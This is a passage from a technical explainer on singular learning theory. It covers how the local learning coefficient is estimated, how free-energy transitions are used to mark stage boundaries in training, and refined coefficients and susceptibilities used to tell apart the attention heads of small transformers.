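The best test of the estimator uses deep linear networks, because Aoyagi's 2024 formula gives their exact learning coefficients. Lau and colleagues generated random networks of six sizes, from about a thousand to 100 million parameters, with close to a hundred networks at most sizes and 54 at the largest. The estimates followed the exact values across the whole range, both at minima the researchers had constructed and at minima found by ordinary training. They tuned the sampler separately for every size, ran chains of 10,000 to 50,000 steps and set $\gamma$ to 1. The test therefore shows that the method can be accurate with long chains and weak localisation, but not how accurate it is with 200-step chains and $\gamma = 100$ on a transformer, where no exact value is available for comparison.

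Absolute LLC estimates for the language model would be hard to interpret. If its loss were quadratic in every direction, its LLC would be half its parameter count, or about 1.5 million. With a multiplier of 21.7, an estimate that large would require the sampled loss to rise by 69,000 nats, but assigning equal probability to every token in the 5,000-token vocabulary gives a loss of only 8.5 nats. The high temperature and strong localisation contribute to the gap between the estimates and half the parameter count, as does degeneracy, so the gap doesn't measure the number of unused weights.

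Comparisons between LLC estimates are more reliable than their absolute values. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR10 dataset with various learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum. Training loss reached zero in most runs, so it could not be used to distinguish them. The estimated LLC was lower with higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum, and runs with lower estimates had higher accuracy on test images. The researchers used the same sampler settings within each comparison and drew conclusions only from the differences. The same precautions apply to a curve of estimates over training. A constant bias does not move the curve's peaks and troughs, but a bias that varies with the local curvature could.

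### Two assumptions that training breaks

The theory behind the LLC assumes that the loss is a negative log likelihood over independent samples. The training loss of a language model averages the error at every position of a text, and the predictions at positions 50 and 51 share 50 tokens of context, so they are not independent. Hoogland and colleagues reply that a loss can meet the condition if it scores a single prediction per text, at a randomly drawn context length. This loss has the same expected value as the training loss, although the two differ on any finite sample. They estimated the LLC with both losses at several checkpoints of the linear regression model. The ordering of the checkpoints was the same, and the estimates were nearly identical except at the last checkpoint, where the training loss gave a higher one. For the language model, they rely on analogy with these results.

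The other assumption is that $w^*$ is a local minimum. A checkpoint from the middle of training is usually not one, because the loss is still falling. On a slope, the sampler should simply walk downhill. The size of the effect follows from the penalised distribution. If the loss near the checkpoint is a plain slope with gradient $g$, the weights settle a little way downhill and the estimate changes by

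$$-\frac{(n\beta)^2\,\lVert g\rVert^2}{\gamma},$$

which is −4.7 for a gradient of length 1 with the language model's settings. Raising $\gamma$ shrinks this error, which helps to explain why Hoogland and colleagues found stable estimates throughout training once the localisation was strong enough. They also point to earlier results. Lau and colleagues recovered the right coefficient at weights that training had only brought close to a minimum, and Chen and colleagues had obtained sensible estimates away from minima in small autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input.

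Hoogland and colleagues call it an open problem why the method works when the weights are not at a minimum of the loss. They speculate that the estimate may be the LLC of some other function, for which the current weights are in equilibrium even though the loss is still falling. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* calls the localising term ad hoc and avoids it by measuring volume with the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of the loss. This divergence measures how far the altered network's predictions differ from those of the original. It is zero at the checkpoint and never negative elsewhere, so every checkpoint is a minimum. The resulting volume shows how far the weights can move before the network's behaviour changes, whether or not the change would improve its predictions.

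## From a learning-coefficient curve to stage boundaries

Hoogland and colleagues used their curve of LLC estimates to divide training into stages. They placed a stage boundary at each plateau, a point where the slope of the curve is zero or close to it. A stage is the stretch of training between two neighbouring boundaries, and the start and end of training also count as boundaries.

Under this rule, a capability forms during a stage, while the LLC is rising or falling, and the boundaries are the pauses before and after. Olsson and colleagues' phase change spans a window of training, so it corresponds to a stage or part of one. A boundary does not mark the moment when a circuit appears. The boundary between LM3 and LM4, for example, comes before the rise in the prefix-matching scores of the model's induction heads.

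Hoogland and colleagues use an analogy with Bayesian learning to justify the rule that plateaus in the LLC separate stages of training. The definition of the LLC does not imply that training has stages or that plateaus separate them. The analogy supports the rule only if a Bayesian learner moves between solutions in jumps, training by gradient descent resembles Bayesian learning closely enough, and a plateau in the LLC marks a time when the model has settled near one solution.

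### Jumps in Bayesian learning

A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights instead of a single setting. It starts from a prior distribution $\varphi(w)$ and, after $n$ samples, gives each setting a probability proportional to $e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)$. This new distribution is the posterior. The probability that falls in a region $W$ of weight space depends on the region's local free energy,

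$$F_n(W) = -\ln \int_W e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw .$$

A region with lower free energy has more posterior probability, and each unit of difference in free energy between two regions multiplies the ratio of their posterior probabilities by $e$, or about 2.7.

The volume law from the previous section shows what the free energy depends on. Let $K$ again be the excess loss over $w^*$, the best setting in the region. If the prior is roughly constant over the region, the integral is proportional to

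$$e^{-nL_n(w^*)}\int_0^\infty e^{-nK}\,c\lambda K^{\lambda-1}\,dK \;\propto\; e^{-nL_n(w^*)}\,n^{-\lambda},$$

and taking the negative logarithm gives

$$F_n(W) \approx nL_n(w^*) + \lambda \ln n + \text{constant}.$$

This is Watanabe's free energy formula. His full version also subtracts $(m-1)\ln\ln n$, which matters when the multiplicity $m$ is above 1.

Doubling $n$ doubles the first term but adds only $0.69\lambda$ to the second. With few samples, a region with a low LLC can therefore hold most of the probability despite its higher loss. As $n$ grows, the loss matters more, and at some critical sample size most of the probability moves to a region with a lower loss and a higher LLC. A sequence of such moves is called the singular learning process.

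### One crossing in numbers

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) calculates such a crossing for a small autoencoder. The network compresses six inputs into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct the inputs from them. It has twelve weights and six biases. Each input has two of the weights, which can be plotted as a point in the plane. In one solution, the 5-gon, five of the points form a regular pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input. In another, the 6-gon, all six points form a hexagon.

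The 6-gon has a lower loss than the 5-gon (0.04819 against 0.06874) and a higher LLC (8.5 against 7). Both LLCs can be explained by counting the directions in parameter space that change the loss, each of which contributes one half. Rotating the whole 6-gon leaves the loss unchanged, so 17 of the 18 directions change it. In the 5-gon, the two weights and the bias of the ignored input can also vary without changing the loss, which leaves 14 directions.

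Chen and colleagues assumed that the constant comes mainly from the prior, a normal distribution that gives less probability to large weights. This adds 3.62 for the 5-gon and 6.38 for the 6-gon, so the two free energies are

$$F_5 = 0.06874\,n + 7\ln n + 3.62, \qquad F_6 = 0.04819\,n + 8.5\ln n + 6.38 .$$

| Samples | Free energy of the 5-gon | Free energy of the 6-gon | Ratio of probabilities |
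|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 54.5 | 61.1 | about 700 to 1 for the 5-gon |
| 601 | 89.7 | 89.7 | even |
| 1,000 | 120.7 | 113.3 | about 1,700 to 1 for the 6-gon |

The curves cross at 601 samples. The odds are about six to one for the 5-gon at 500 samples and six to one for the 6-gon at 700. Without the constants, the curves would cross at about 445 samples, so the terms that the formula leaves unspecified matter considerably at this scale.

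The formula holds in the limit of large $n$, and it was not obvious it would work with a few hundred samples. Chen and colleagues checked by drawing weights from the actual posterior, with ten datasets at each sample size, and sorting the draws by the shape the points formed. The 6-gon became more common than the 5-gon between 600 and 700 samples, as predicted. Below about 400 samples the sorting became unreliable, and they advise against reading much into the comparison there.

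### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

Gradient descent makes a small update to a single setting of the weights with each batch, so it is not guaranteed to follow the posterior. Earlier research derived a match between stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Bayesian inference, but *Almost Bayesian* (2025) objects that the derivation requires quadratic minima, which degenerate networks do not have.

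Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, found that SGD with a fixed learning rate balances the training loss against the entropy of the weights, a measure of how widely they spread. In models with more than enough weights to fit their training data, SGD at low learning rates minimised only the loss. Their free energy is a thermodynamic quantity and differs from Watanabe's, so the result bears on the analogy only indirectly, but it suggests that a trade-off between loss and volume depends on model size and the training recipe.

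The most direct evidence comes from the autoencoder, which Chen and colleagues trained with SGD on 1,000 fixed samples. They started near a four-sided solution so that runs would pass through solutions with a high loss. The loss stayed flat at the values of known polygon solutions and dropped sharply between them, and the estimated LLC rose sharply at each drop. Fewer than ten of the 30 random seeds produced such a transition. The LLC estimates for the most degenerate solutions were negative, although their order was right.

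The sample size in the free energy formula has no counterpart in these runs. A Bayesian learner makes transitions because it receives more data, whereas SGD had all 1,000 samples from the start and made its transitions as the steps accumulated. The formula gives a critical sample size of about 380 for the move from one variant of the 4-gon to the 5-gon. Several SGD runs made this move, but the critical sample size can't be used to predict the step at which it happens.

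SGD also failed to make a transition that the posterior makes. With 1,000 samples, the 6-gon has about 1,700 times the posterior probability of the 5-gon, but Chen and colleagues never saw a training run move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon. They suggest that this move may have a low probability at each step, and they note that high loss between two regions can keep training from crossing. They say that transitions in training and in the posterior need not be related, but propose a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that when training moves from one solution to another, the posterior also moves between them at some sample size. Their free energy calculations supported this for most of the transitions they observed. For two others, the posterior transition would occur at such small sample sizes that the result was inconclusive.

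Later tests in other small systems have given mixed results. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to find cheese in a grid. The agent's regret, the gap between the best achievable reward and its own, fell in steps while its estimated LLC rose. Elliott and colleagues still describe the connection between the Bayesian theory and SGD training of transformers as conjectural.

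Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether the change in free energy predicts how long a transition takes. Of 500 small networks trained to add numbers modulo 53, 168 memorised their training examples first and generalised later, a delay known as grokking. Their transition times were only weakly related to the change in free energy. In 60 runs of a toy autoencoder like Chen and colleagues', the relation was positive or negative depending on the method used to detect transitions. The resemblance between gradient descent and Bayesian learning therefore remains a working assumption for a transformer trained on text.

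### Whether a plateau means a settled model

In the autoencoder, a plateau in the learning coefficient is easy to interpret because the loss is also flat and the weights form a recognisable polygon. The network spends most of its time near one solution or another and changes quickly in between. Hoogland and colleagues expect larger models to change more gradually and settle only briefly, but they do not test this separately. Two of the four boundaries in their linear regression model are also clearly visible in the loss curve, but the language model's boundaries are not.

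A smooth curve that rises and later falls must have zero slope at its peak, whether or not the model has settled there. Because the local learning coefficient (LLC) is a single number for the whole network, its slope can also reach zero when one group of heads becomes more degenerate while another becomes less so. Zero slope is therefore consistent with a settled model but does not prove that the model has settled. The best check on stage boundaries placed at zero-slope points is whether independent measurements, such as the prefix-matching score, change within the resulting stages.

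### Stages in which the LLC falls

The free energy formula also restricts which jumps a Bayesian learner can make. Setting the free energies of an old and a new region equal gives

$$n\,\Delta L + \Delta\lambda \,\ln n + \Delta c = 0,$$

where each $\Delta$ is the new region's value minus the old one's and $c$ is the constant term. Suppose that the constants are equal. If the new region has a lower loss, the first term is negative, and the equation can hold only if $\Delta\lambda$ is positive. If both the loss and the LLC are lower in the new region, that region has more probability at every sample size above 1, and the learner never has to switch to it.

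The standard transition therefore raises the LLC, but the language model's LLC falls during LM3. The regression model's LLC also falls during two consecutive stages, LR3 and LR4, while performance on typical inputs continues to improve. A difference in the constants could in principle produce a transition that lowers the LLC if the prior strongly favoured the old region, but only where $n$ is small enough for the constants to matter.

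Hoogland and colleagues point out that lowering the LLC at constant loss would also reduce the free energy. This explains why the new region is preferable, but it would have been preferable all along, so the delay in reaching it would have to come from the route that training takes. They call a full theoretical account of these stages an open problem. Their rule for placing stage boundaries treats rises and falls in the LLC alike, but the standard transition does not support applying it to falls.

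### Finding the plateaus

LLC estimates from neighbouring checkpoints differ partly by chance, so the raw slope between them is too noisy to use. Hoogland and colleagues therefore use a Gaussian process, a statistical method for drawing a smooth curve through noisy points. They then calculate the slope of this curve numerically with respect to the logarithm of the training step $t$, to compensate for the LLC changing more slowly as training goes on.

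A step counts as a boundary in either of two cases:

- the slope crosses zero there, so that the LLC has a peak or a trough;
- the slope comes close to zero without crossing it, its absolute value is below a chosen tolerance, and that value is lower than at the points on either side.

Without the comparison with neighbouring points, one flat stretch could yield several adjacent boundaries. A program can find all the stages once someone has chosen the settings, but choosing them requires judgement. Hoogland and colleagues name four settings that affect the result: the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the choice between $t$ and $\ln t$, and the tolerance.

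The curve cannot show a plateau that starts and ends between two checkpoints. Heavy smoothing can hide a short plateau or a shallow dip, and light smoothing can leave noise that looks like extra plateaus. This problem is worst late in training, when the language model's estimates are noisiest. The slope suggests that LM5 might consist of several stages, but Hoogland and colleagues draw no conclusion from this. When they trained the model with five random seeds, LM1 to LM4 appeared every time, but LM5 split further in three runs.

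The choice between $t$ and $\ln t$ affects only some of the boundaries. The two slopes are related by

$$\frac{d\hat\lambda}{d\ln t} = t\,\frac{d\hat\lambda}{dt},$$

so for a given smooth curve they are zero at the same steps, and peaks and troughs stay where they are. Near-zero slopes are another matter. Suppose that the LLC rises by 0.002 per step at step 1,000 and by 0.0005 per step at step 10,000. Measured per step, the curve is flatter at the later point. Measured against $\ln t$, the slopes are 2 and 5, and the curve is flatter at the earlier one. A tolerance of 3 on the logarithmic scale would admit only step 1,000 as a possible boundary.

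The boundaries also depend on using the LLC rather than another measure. For the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues computed the trace and largest eigenvalue of the Hessian throughout training, and these curvature measures revealed only one of the four boundaries.

### Turning points and flat spots

At a turning point, the LLC changes direction, so its slope must cross zero and the point counts as a boundary regardless of the tolerance. At a flat spot, the LLC pauses and then continues in the same direction. Its slope may never reach zero, so whether the pause counts as a boundary depends on the tolerance. The language model has two boundaries of each kind.

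| Boundary | LLC before | LLC after | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 to LM2 | rises | rises | flat spot |
| LM2 to LM3 | rises | falls | turning point |
| LM3 to LM4 | falls | rises | turning point |
| LM4 to LM5 | rises | rises | flat spot |

LM3 lies between the two turning points, so its boundaries can be located without a tolerance. It is also the only stage that the free energy formula does not account for. Its boundaries still depend on the smoothing, since heavy enough smoothing would remove the dip and both boundaries with it. LM4, in which the induction heads form, begins at a turning point and ends at a flat spot. Its start is therefore better determined than its end, and a stricter tolerance could merge it with LM5.

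## The learning coefficient of single attention heads

An LLC curve for the whole network does not show which heads are changing. Suppose the loss is a sum of two terms that depend on separate sets of weights, so their coefficients add. If one coefficient rises from 20 to 24 while the other falls from 20 to 16, the total stays at 40 and the curve is flat.

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) estimated the LLC of each head separately. Their model was a two-layer attention-only transformer with eight heads in each layer. They used the training run from which Hoogland and colleagues had derived stages LM1 to LM5, then trained three more models with different random seeds.

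### Restricting the weights and changing the data

Their method refines the LLC in two ways. One restricts the sampler to the weights of a single component, such as a head, and the other measures the loss on different text. Let $v$ be the weights of the chosen component $C$, and let $u$ be all the other weights, which stay at their trained values $u^*$. Let $L'$ be the loss on text from a source $q'$. The relevant volume is now a volume of settings of $v$ alone,

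$$V_C(\epsilon) = \operatorname{vol}\{v \text{ near } v^* : L'(u^*,v) - L'(u^*,v^*) < \epsilon\},$$

and the refined LLC is

$$\lambda(w^*; C, q') = -\lim_{\epsilon \to 0}\log_2 \frac{V_C(\epsilon/2)}{V_C(\epsilon)}.$$

This is the same exponent as before, since halving the threshold divides the volume by $2^\lambda$. The estimator keeps its form too, but averages over $v$ only:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*; C, q') = n\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[L'_n(u^*,v)\big] - L'_n(u^*,v^*)\Big), \qquad p(v) \propto \exp\Big\{-n\beta L'_n(u^*,v) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert v - v^*\rVert^2\Big\}.$$

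| Estimate | Weights that move | Text for the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LLC | all | training data |
| Weight-refined LLC | one component | training data |
| Data-refined LLC | all | another source |
| Weight- and data-refined LLC | one component | another source |

For weight refinement, the program keeps only the part of each SGLD update that moves $v$. For data refinement, it draws the batches for both the gradient and the recorded loss from $q'$.

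Wang and colleagues set $n\beta$ to 30 and $\gamma$ to 200, and ran four chains of 200 steps, so each estimate uses 800 recorded losses. An estimate of 30 means that random movement of one head's weights raised the loss by one nat on average. At the end of training, the estimates for single heads were roughly 20 to 50.

Sixteen estimates of that size add up to 300 or more, yet the estimate for the whole network stayed below 200. Even exact refined LLCs need not add up to the LLC of the whole network. For $L = (w_1 + w_2)^2$, the two weights together have $\lambda = 1/2$, and so does each weight on its own. For $L = w_1^2 w_2^2$ at the origin, the two weights together also have $\lambda = 1/2$, but each weight on its own has $\lambda = 0$, because the loss stays at zero as long as the other weight is zero. So one cannot use subtraction to divide a rise or dip in the whole-network curve among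 the heads.

The product also shows that a head's refined LLC depends on the rest of the network. If $w_1$ stays at zero while $w_2$ moves from 0 to 1, the coefficient of $w_1$ rises from 0 to $1/2$. Similarly, the refined LLC of a previous-token head could rise because an induction head in the next layer starts using its output.

Data refinement makes it even less likely that the estimate starts from a local minimum. There is no reason to expect weights trained on mixed text to minimize the loss on code, for example, and if changing a head's weights can lower that loss, the estimate will be too low. Wang and colleagues do not claim that their values are accurate for a transformer, but they have some confidence in how the values rank the heads.

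### How the sixteen curves diverge

Wang and colleagues label heads by layer and position, counting from zero, so 1:6 is the seventh head of the second layer. They sort the heads into four types by their behaviour at the end of training. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, usually three or four, that may have gaps. The term covers ordinary n-grams and the skip-trigrams that a one-layer model can learn.

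| Type | First layer | Second layer | Behaviour at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0:1, 0:4 | none | attends to the preceding token |
| Current-token | 0:5 | none | attends almost entirely to the current token |
| Induction | none | 1:6, 1:7 | continues repeated sequences |
| Multigram | 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6, 0:7 | 1:0 to 1:5 | completes common sequences, including pairs of brackets |

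Early in training, while the model learns bigrams (LM1) and then multigrams (LM2), the weight-refined curves of the heads look similar. They separate as previous-token heads and then induction heads form (LM3 and LM4) and continue to develop differently until the end of training (LM5). Heads of the same type have curves of similar height and shape, with peaks and troughs at similar times. In all four runs, the curves of the multigram heads begin to fall after LM2.

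By the end of training, the second-layer heads with the highest LLC estimates are those that have memorised the most multigrams, while the induction heads and a bracket-matching head have lower estimates. The number of multigrams a head has memorised accounts for about 80 per cent of the variance in its final estimate ($r^2$ is 0.78 in the first layer and 0.81 in the second), though each figure is based on at most eight heads. This makes sense if the LLC measures how much information it takes to specify a head, since a long list of sequences takes more than a rule such as "copy what came next last time".

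To check whether the types were visible in the curves, the researchers ran four clustering algorithms without giving them the labels. Each head's input was its curve on the training data joined to its curve on code from GitHub. With two groups in the second layer, three of the four algorithms put the induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, in one group and the six multigram heads in the other. With three groups, all four algorithms separated the induction heads from the rest. In the first layer, all four separated the multigram heads from the rest, but only two split the current-token head from the previous-token heads.

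The other three runs gave a stricter test, because the heads had different roles in each.

| Run | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

Wang and colleagues took the clusters from run 1 and assigned the curves of the other runs to them. With two clusters in the second layer, this picked out exactly the induction heads in all three runs. The method was less reliable in the first layer. It recovered all three head types in run 4, but in run 2 it grouped another head with the current-token head, and in run 3 no number of clusters separated the current-token head from the multigram heads.

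### Two induction heads that form at different times

In run 1, the two induction heads had nearly the same weight-refined LLC on the training data at the end of training, which might suggest that they are duplicates. Code is a useful contrast because it often repeats names and syntax, but many set phrases of ordinary prose are rare in it. Wang and colleagues predicted that computing the loss on code instead would raise the estimates for induction heads and lower them for heads that specialise in phrases uncommon in code. The measurements agreed with both predictions.

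The switch also distinguished the two induction heads, giving 1:6 a much higher estimate on code than 1:7. The researchers inferred that 1:6 had specialised in the kinds of repetition found in code. To check this, they replaced each head's output with its average over the dataset (mean ablation) and looked at the predictions that worsened most. These involved more punctuation and special characters for 1:6, and more natural language for 1:7. The check consists of selected examples, but it does not use the LLC.

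On code, the curve's steepest rise and its peak also came several thousand steps later for 1:6 than for 1:7. To test whether the heads formed at different times, Wang and colleagues ablated one induction head and tracked the model's in-context learning score. With 1:7 ablated, so that only 1:6 could do induction, the score improved at about the time when the curve of 1:6 peaked on code. With 1:6 ablated, it improved at about the time when the curve of 1:7 peaked. When the sampler could move both heads together, the peak on code came when the intact model's score stopped improving.

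In this run, the apparent single event in the whole model's score was therefore two events, thousands of steps apart. Runs 2 and 3 each had only one induction head, so staggered formation can't be a general feature of the induction circuit in models of this design.

The researchers also estimated the LLC of the whole network on encyclopaedia text, children's stories, scientific abstracts and text in French and Spanish. The resulting curves resembled the original, shifted up or down, with small changes in the position of the boundaries. Only programming languages produced a different shape, in which the formation of the induction circuit stood out more clearly.

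### The multigram circuit and the dip in LM3

The LLC of the whole network falls during LM3, while the model develops previous-token heads. The LLCs of the multigram heads also fall in this stage, which suggests that much of the change happens outside the induction circuit.

Wang and colleagues suspected that some heads were giving up simple multigrams to make room for predictions that need both layers. To measure this, they trained a one-layer attention-only transformer and used its predictions, in place of real text, as the target for the loss:

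$$L_{\text{one-layer}}(w) = \operatorname*{average}_{x}\; D_{KL}\big(p_1(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,p_2(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the next-token probabilities of the one-layer and the two-layer model, $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, and $x$ ranges over the contexts at every position of every text. Since a one-layer model can learn only simple multigrams, a head's LLC under this loss reflects how much it contributes to predicting simple multigrams.

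Early in training these estimates were close to the ordinary weight-refined ones. Around LM3 they began to drop relative to them, which the researchers read as a loss of information about simple multigrams. The relative drop was largest for the previous-token, current-token and induction heads, and for the multigram heads in the first layer. The first three types dropped because they were still helping to predict simple multigrams at 8,500 steps, roughly where LM3 ends, but served other functions by the end of training. The drop for the first-layer multigram heads was surprising, because ablation showed that they were involved in multigram prediction throughout.

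Three further observations led Wang and colleagues to propose that these heads had become part of a second circuit, the multigram circuit, in which multigram heads in the first layer pass information to those in the second.

- **Changes of role.** At 8,500 steps, ablating 0:7 mainly harmed completions such as "transactions" and "Fitzgerald". At the end of training it harmed the closing of brackets and quotation marks, which is also the speciality of 1:5. Other patterns moved between layers. Head 0:0 at first predicted "ago" after phrases such as "one year", and by the end 1:0 had taken this over.
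- **Dependence between layers.** The researchers ablated the first-layer multigram heads, recorded the output of 1:5 and inserted that output into an otherwise normal run. This isolates what 1:5 receives from those heads. On sentences with a quotation nested inside parentheses, the substitution raised the loss from the time when the proposed change of role took place. On sentences without nesting it did some harm during LM4 but little by the end of LM5.
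- **Composition scores.** K-composition between the multigram heads of the two layers fell during LM2 and rose again during LM4. Over the same part of LM4, composition between first-layer multigram heads and the induction heads began to fall.

The substitution test is the strongest of these because it measures the effect of changing the model, although it covers only one second-layer head on a synthetic set of sentences. The composition scores are weaker evidence. For first-layer multigram heads they stayed between roughly 0.02 and 0.08, close to the chance level of about 0.06 for this model's 256-dimensional residual stream, while those of the previous-token heads reached about 0.15. The scores of all the first-layer multigram heads reversed direction together, which supports the circuit, but their size does not.

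On this account, multigram heads in both layers memorise simple sequences independently until around the end of LM3. The first-layer heads then lose some of these sequences and take on a supporting role, while the second-layer heads move on to more complex ones. This happens as the induction circuit is forming, and some heads that end up in it also start out predicting multigrams. Heads that shrink during this period may therefore be reorganising, which would explain how the LLC can fall while the model's predictions keep improving.

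The dip in the whole-network curve is not a reliable sign of this process. Hoogland and colleagues found LM1 to LM4 in all five of their seeds, but Wang and colleagues report that some of their runs had no LM3, meaning the whole-network LLC never fell. The refined LLCs of the multigram heads fell even in those runs, so rises elsewhere in the network may have hidden these falls. Sampler settings may also matter. In run 1 the dip flattened on several data sources, and the researchers thought their higher $n\beta$ was a more likely cause than the data.

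### How independent the head labels are

The agreement between head types and LLC curves is informative only if the types were assigned without using the curves. The labels for previous-token and induction heads meet this condition. Hoogland and colleagues had already assigned them to run 1 from attention patterns, using the previous-token and prefix-matching scores, and Wang and colleagues started from those labels.

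They ablated each of the remaining heads and, from a sample of 100,000 token predictions, collected the 1,000 that worsened most. A program then tried to match each prediction to a repeated sequence, a pair of brackets, a skip n-gram or an n-gram, in that order. The head's type was the pattern that accounted for the largest share, even if that share was small. Head 0:7, for instance, counts as a bracket head although the program recognised brackets in only 23 per cent of its cases, compared with 98 per cent for head 1:5. The researchers inspected many of the unexplained cases by hand. "Multigram head" is partly a default category for heads that are neither induction heads nor heads with a fixed attention pattern.

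The clustering was also not entirely blind, because Wang and colleagues chose the number of clusters by looking at the curves. The usual measures of cluster quality work badly with eight curves per layer. The clustering confirms that known types have distinct curves, but it would not have revealed the types to someone who lacked the labels. The transfer to other seeds and the prediction about 1:6 and code are better evidence, because in both cases predictions from the curves could have been wrong.

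Simpler methods recover some of the same results. Wang and colleagues also tracked ablation scores over training, and the scores of the previous-token heads and 1:7 rose distinctively during LM4. Head 1:6 was harder to distinguish by ablation than by its LLC, while 0:0, which attends to spaces for part of training, was easier. The trace of the Hessian, restricted to single heads, separated some of the head types but gave noisier curves, and in the second layer it did not clearly distinguish 1:6 from the multigram heads.

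The researchers also tried the method on Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter language model, comparing each head's LLC on GitHub code with its LLC on the training data. In one layer, the outlier was the model's only previous-token head. In the next, the heads fell into two groups. Based on their prefix-matching scores, all but one of the heads in the group with the larger relative increase on code were induction heads.

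### From refined LLCs to susceptibilities

Comparing estimates on code and on mixed text amounts to asking how a head's LLC responds to a change in the data. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, turned this into a derivative, which they call a susceptibility. Let $\phi_C$ be the excess loss when only the weights of component $C$ move. Its average over the sampled weights, times $n\beta$, is the weight-refined LLC. Now mix a small share $h$ of text from another source into the training data, so that the loss becomes $L + h\,\Delta L$, where $\Delta L$ is the loss on the new source minus the loss on the old one. The sampler draws weights in proportion to $e^{-n\beta(L + h\Delta L)}$, and differentiating the average of $\phi_C$ at $h = 0$ gives

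$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\,\mathbb{E}[\phi_C] = -\operatorname{Cov}\big(\phi_C,\ \Delta L\big).$$

The right-hand side uses only weights sampled on the original data, so we don't have to run a new chain for each altered dataset. The new source can be a single token in its context, in which case $\Delta L$ is the loss on that token minus the average loss.

The sign of a susceptibility can be interpreted once each head's average has been subtracted. If changes to an induction head's weights that raise the overall loss also tend to raise the loss on a repeated token, the covariance is positive and the susceptibility is negative. Baker and colleagues then say that the head expresses this continuation. If the loss on the token tends to fall when the overall loss rises, the susceptibility is positive and the head suppresses the continuation.

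Baker and colleagues computed these values for every head in the same kind of two-layer model, using 20,000 tokens from each of a range of datasets, and applied principal component analysis to each layer separately. The first component explained 95.3 per cent of the variance in the first layer and 99.1 per cent in the second. It was nearly uniform across heads and mostly reflected where words begin and end. The second component explained 1.83 per cent of the variance in the first layer and 0.39 per cent in the second, but it divided the heads into two groups. Heads 0:1, 0:4, 0:5, 1:6 and 1:7 had positive loadings, and all the others had negative ones. In the data, this component contrasted repeated sequences with word endings. They conclude that the first group of heads expresses induction patterns and the other heads suppress them, and that the roles are reversed for word endings.

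They identify the positive group with the induction circuit, and the same division appeared in all four seeds they examined. This is striking because the analysis received no information about attention patterns. But the result depends on a very small share of the variance, and recognising the group as a circuit required earlier labels. Each layer was analysed separately, so the heads of the two layers belong together only in the sense that they respond to similar text. The analysis did not measure whether one head reads the output of another. Including head 0:5 is also debatable, since Wang and colleagues had described its role as unclear and found that its composition with the second-layer multigram heads rose sharply towards the end of LM4.

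Baker and colleagues consider sampling quality their main limitation and say that the effect of the sampler's settings on susceptibilities is still poorly understood. They also expect principal component analysis to be too simple for larger models. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) replaces it with UMAP, which arranges points in a few dimensions so that similar points stay close together, and tracks the arrangement of token susceptibilities through training. The resulting shape has a long axis from expression to suppression, and a layering across it that corresponds to the induction circuit. It also develops a "spacing fin", a previously unknown structure that the researchers link to counting spacing tokens. The shape developed similarly across seeds. The induction result tests the method against a circuit that researchers already understood, and the match is mainly visual. The spacing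 fin is a more demanding test because there was no known circuit to look for.

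## What has to come before an induction head

In the two-layer language model, induction heads form after the model has learned bigrams and multigrams and after previous-token heads have appeared. This order alone does not show that the earlier developments are prerequisites. An earlier development may be a part of the circuit, which cannot work without it, or a cause that makes it possible for the circuit to form or makes it form sooner. It may also come earlier without being either.

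Researchers can show that something is part of the induction circuit by removing it from a trained model, or by arguing from what the architecture can compute. To show that it causes induction heads to form, they have to supply or withhold it during training and see whether the heads form sooner, later or not at all. To show that it appears earlier, they need only a series of checkpoints. Something can have one of these properties without the others, since a part may be the last piece to form and a cause may be gone from the model by the end of training.

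The possible prerequisites for an induction head are a second layer, attention to the previous token, positional information, the statistics of bigrams and longer sequences, and repeated patterns in the training data.

### Supplying the previous-token step

To test whether one-layer models lack induction heads mainly because their keys carry no information about the preceding token, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head has a trainable number $\alpha$, and the key at position $j$ becomes a mixture of two ordinary keys:

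$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}.$$

The function $\sigma$ maps $\alpha$ to a value between 0 and 1. The first token has no predecessor, so it keeps its own key. If training drives $\sigma(\alpha)$ towards 0, the key at "urs" is built from the "D" before it. A single head can then attend from a later "D" to "urs" without relying on an earlier layer.

One-layer models with smeared keys gained the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack. In models with two or more layers, smeared keys made the gain come earlier in training. The circuit therefore needs the identity of the preceding token in its keys, and a standard model uses a second layer to put it there. The one-layer result also weakens the objection that the phase change consists of learning to compose layers in general, because a one-layer model has no earlier head to compose with.

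In deeper models, supplying the previous-token step makes the change happen earlier, which shows that the step is a cause of the change as well as a part of it. Olsson and colleagues rate this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones, where other mechanisms may contribute and the mechanism may change later in training.

Smeared keys supply attention to the previous token, copy that token's identity, and place it where the induction head's keys can read it. The experiment can't show which of these was limiting the circuit's formation.

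### Clamping one step at a time

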